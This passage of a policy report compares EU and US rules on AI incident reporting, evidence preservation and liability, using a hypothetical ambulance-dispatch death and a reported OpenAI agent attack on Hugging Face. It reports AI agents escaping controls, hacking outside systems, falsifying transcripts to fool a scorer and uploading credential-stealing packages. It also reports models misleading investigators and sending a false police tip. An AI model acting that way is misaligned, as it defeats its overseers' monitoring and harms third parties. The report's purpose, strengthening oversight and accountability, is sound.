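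| Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which covers incident reports, gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, and the amendments did not change that. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. If the man had died in March 2027, the company would probably have had no duty under the AI Act to log the call or report his death.

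Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before its deadline has to comply with the rules only if the developer substantially modifies it afterwards. One sale before the deadline is enough to exempt later copies of the same design. If the company had started selling its software in November 2027, the logging duty would depend on whether the March update was a significant change to the design, and the company would have a reason to describe it as minor. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a public ambulance service, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

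A developer whose AI is part of a medical device reports deaths and injuries under device law, and uses Article 73 of the EU AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights. For other systems, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system and a way to make developers take responsibility. The Commission had not published a final version by summer 2026, a year after it was due.

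### What the family would have to prove

The man's family could sue the company for compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive imposes strict liability, so the family would have to prove only a defect, the harm and a causal link between them.

The directive counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it as a hosted service. This settles a question in Europe that American courts are still considering in the lawsuits over ChatGPT. Information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, so the company could not defend itself by showing that the January version had been safe.

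If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter if the evidence were a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

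The family would normally have to prove each point, but the court must presume some of them under certain conditions:

| What the court presumes | Condition | How it could arise in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required | It refuses to hand over its tests of the March update |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The software cannot record its rankings, although the AI Act requires logs |
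| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The software freezes and ranks every call as low priority |
| Causation | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The model underrates heart attacks, and the man died of one after a long wait |
| Defect, causation or both | Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and the family shows that the point is likely | Nobody can explain the ranking, but tests show that the update made such errors much more common |

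The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the last row, the probability of causation could help the family, but national courts will have to decide how high it must be for causation to be "likely".

The presumption for undisclosed evidence is stronger than what the plaintiffs obtained in the Tesla case, where the judge declined to treat the defect as proved after the company failed to produce its crash data. A European claimant would not have to show that the company deliberately withheld evidence.

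But a court can order disclosure only of evidence that still exists. The family has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. The minimum period for keeping logs is six months. If the family sued in 2030, the company could have deleted the log of the call more than a year earlier without breaking that rule. The family would then have to show that a defect was likely without the best evidence of it. Keeping logs for at least as long as people have to sue would solve this, although personal details in emergency calls would need strong protection throughout.

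The delay to the AI Act also weakens the directive. The directive's preamble gives the lack of a legally required logging function as an example of a broken safety rule. Until the Act's logging duty starts in December 2027, claimants cannot use a breach of it to establish a defect.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the family's rights would depend on what their country had enacted. If the country had missed the deadline, the family could not rely directly on the directive against a private company. A court would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the family might have a claim against the state for the delay.

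### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier, including those against deployers. The Product Liability Directive mainly covers manufacturers and others who supply a product, so if the man's family believes that the ambulance service trained its dispatchers badly, they have to use the ordinary law of their own country.

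For an investigator, the most useful part of the proposal was the power it would have given courts over evidence. A court could have ordered a company to disclose and preserve evidence about a high-risk system. It could have ordered disclosure even before a lawsuit, if the company had refused a request and the potential claim was plausible. The family could therefore have sought the log within the six months for which it had to be kept. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

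The proposal would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, if that was reasonably likely and the output had led to the harm. Claimants would usually still have had to prove the fault itself, which is often the hardest part. When the proposal was withdrawn, losing this presumption therefore mattered less to them than losing the chance to secure evidence early. The withdrawal also affected businesses, which could have used the new rules. The Product Liability Directive lets only natural persons claim, for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they did not use professionally.

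### The same death in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most powerful models. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that built emergency-call software on another company's model would not be a frontier developer.

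Even if it were, it would have nothing to report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four events that SB 53 treats as a "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
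3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The threshold for a catastrophe is about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A single late ambulance is not one of the four kinds of reportable incident. A developer with a reportable incident must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Governor of California (2025), members of the public can also report incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply.

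Sidhu and colleagues point out that New York's final law adopts California's definition. The New York law sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also requires incident reports and adds an annual independent audit.

These laws leave out ordinary deaths because legislators were aiming at catastrophes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about frontier risks for future policy. The state trusts companies to design and publish their own safety practices, and government bodies then check their claims.

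The man's family would have to rely on an ordinary lawsuit. American courts already give plaintiffs broad rights to demand documents, and a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect to be sued. Until then, it may delete its logs in the normal course of business unless another rule requires it to keep them. If nobody suspected the software for a year, the logs could be gone, leaving an American family in much the same position as a European one.

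### The Hugging Face incident under both systems

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody died, but the incident was relevant to how well developers control their models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU.

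The absence of deaths and injuries explains most of the California result. The fourth trigger, deception, is harder to rule out because some agents falsified their transcripts in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But the agents seem to have been trying to deceive an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that counts as subverting their developer's monitoring.

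It is also unclear how anyone would show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that a developer cannot judge this with confidence. In its proposals for amending SB 53, which appear alongside *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, LawAI also points out that public information does not establish whether the research model behind most of the attack was large enough to count as a frontier model.

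The EU rule that mattered was not Article 73 but Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
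- serious harm to property or the environment

Of the harms in the definition, only harm to property plausibly covers the attack, and LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects. Under a literal reading of the definition, OpenAI would not have been required to report the incident.

The Commission has tried to close this gap through guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same and gives signatories five days to make a first report of such a breach. Signatories should also keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. Neither text binds a court, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment, so LawAI argues that they cover attacks by models as well as attacks on them. That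 interpretation fits the purpose of the rule, because regulators need to know when a model attacks someone.

The research model may also have fallen outside the AI Act, which mainly covers models that developers have put on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the incident, and it had gone on sale on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to describe the research model too. If OpenAI had used only the unreleased model, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

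OpenAI's report to the EU is weak evidence that the law works. In May 2026 its agents had uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software repository, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The consequences in Europe may still be serious. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. These investigations could test whether the Act covers a company's internal experiments.

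Hugging Face would struggle to get compensation in either the European Union or the United States. It cannot claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive because it is a company. In the United States, LawAI sees a reasonable argument that the main federal anti-hacking law covers attacks by AI agents, but courts would have to decide whether the developer had the necessary intent. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues that the law needs three changes before AI companies will be held accountable for what their systems do.

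### Reports without an investigation

Lowering the thresholds would bring in more reports, but investigators would still lack evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that the three state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

California's SB 53 requires a developer's incident report to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. A few sentences about the attack on Hugging Face could satisfy those requirements, but the outside investigators needed more than a thousand transcripts. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

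New York has a similar problem. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents. They also warn that some models have learned in training to mislead testers and investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. A report based only on a model's own transcript could therefore be wrong even if the company were honest.

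The EU goes further, since Article 73 requires developers to investigate and assess the risk. But the company conducts the investigation itself, and EU law does not require an independent one. The duty to keep logs applies whether or not an incident has happened, so it preserves evidence that nobody yet knows is important better than any of the state laws do. The six-month retention period may still be too short, and the logs need not contain everything an investigator would want.

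Sidhu and colleagues describe a fuller record containing the technical and organisational evidence that investigators need. The technical evidence includes what users asked, what agents did, and changes to the agents' tasks or permissions. The organisational evidence includes design changes after release, the safeguards the organisation had documented, and who approved each decision. In the OpenAI case, organisational evidence would have helped outsiders examine why staff let the test continue after the June alert.

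California's Executive Order N-9-26 tells officials to recommend changes to the state's law, including a wider definition of an incident that would cover events like the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI wants developers to report observable events, such as a model bypassing its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, even if no one is harmed. Such a rule would be easier to apply than a test of catastrophic risk. LawAI also wants the state to have investigative powers like those its staff have proposed for a federal investigator. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

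The legislature had already passed two related bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, in August 2026 and sent them to the governor. As first introduced, AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have let independent bodies certify models. Neither proposal was mainly about preserving evidence after an incident.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends seven changes to the American state laws and the EU rules. The right-hand column applies each one to the Hugging Face incident:

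| Recommendation | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Regulators could have heard about the agents' message boards in May or June |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The unreleased research model would clearly have been included |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Outsiders would not have depended on OpenAI's invitation |
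| Make it easier to trace agents to their source | Hugging Face could have identified the attackers sooner |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators might have had exact times for each action |
| Test *safe harbours*, which protect companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI would have had less reason to wait until someone was harmed |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Regulators could have asked whether the repairs in early July were enough, and warned other developers |

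Near-miss reporting looks the most valuable of these for preventing harm, because OpenAI saw warning signs more than six weeks before the attack. For an investigator after the event, the duty to preserve data matters most, because nobody can recover a record that the company never made or has since destroyed, whereas a regulator can still open an independent inquiry months late.

Cost is an obvious objection, although storing text should be cheap. If the 1,300 transcripts in the OpenAI inquiry averaged five million tokens each, at about four bytes a token, they would fill 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Copies of models and their surroundings take much more space. Reviewing the records is more expensive still, and Anthropic had to review millions of transcripts to confirm four serious incidents. Companies would overwhelm the regulator if they reported every suspicious transcript, so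 a near-miss rule has to be limited to a short list of clear events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission.

Companies also worry that a good report may reveal a security flaw that others could exploit, details of how a model works, or users' private conversations. These risks are a strong reason to withhold parts of a report from the public, but they do little to justify withholding them from a regulator. California may share incident reports with other government bodies, and the public receives only a yearly summary. LawAI argues that the rules are too restrictive in barring the state from passing a report to other developers exposed to the same failure. It suggests sending those developers confidential alerts and publishing anonymised findings for everyone else.

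The fear of self-incrimination is harder to answer. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. American companies, unlike their employees, have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, so the problem is mainly one of incentives. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. In the EU, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop anyone from using the facts in it.

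A sensible safe harbour would protect the report but not the underlying evidence, much as American law does with the NTSB's crash reports. A regulator could also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could escape responsibility for a serious harm by being the first to report it.

### Federal guidance and a planned reporting process

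The US federal government began building its own incident reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The practice form the model was supposed to use had failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government.

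The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing advanced agents. The guidance defines a *control incident* as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause.

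Under this definition, the agents' escapes at OpenAI in May and early July would probably have counted as control incidents, before any attack on Hugging Face. The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

According to Hoefer, the agencies recommend that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root causes, write a report, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. These practices come much closer to what LaRoche wants than any of the state laws do, and tamper-resistant logs would address the falsified transcripts in the OpenAI case. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer that deletes its transcripts doesn't break any rule in the guidance.

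Even a compulsory process would need to deal with slow detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of about two months. A 15-day deadline that starts on discovery would not have prevented most of that delay. LawAI wants California to require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot postpone their duty to report by failing to look.
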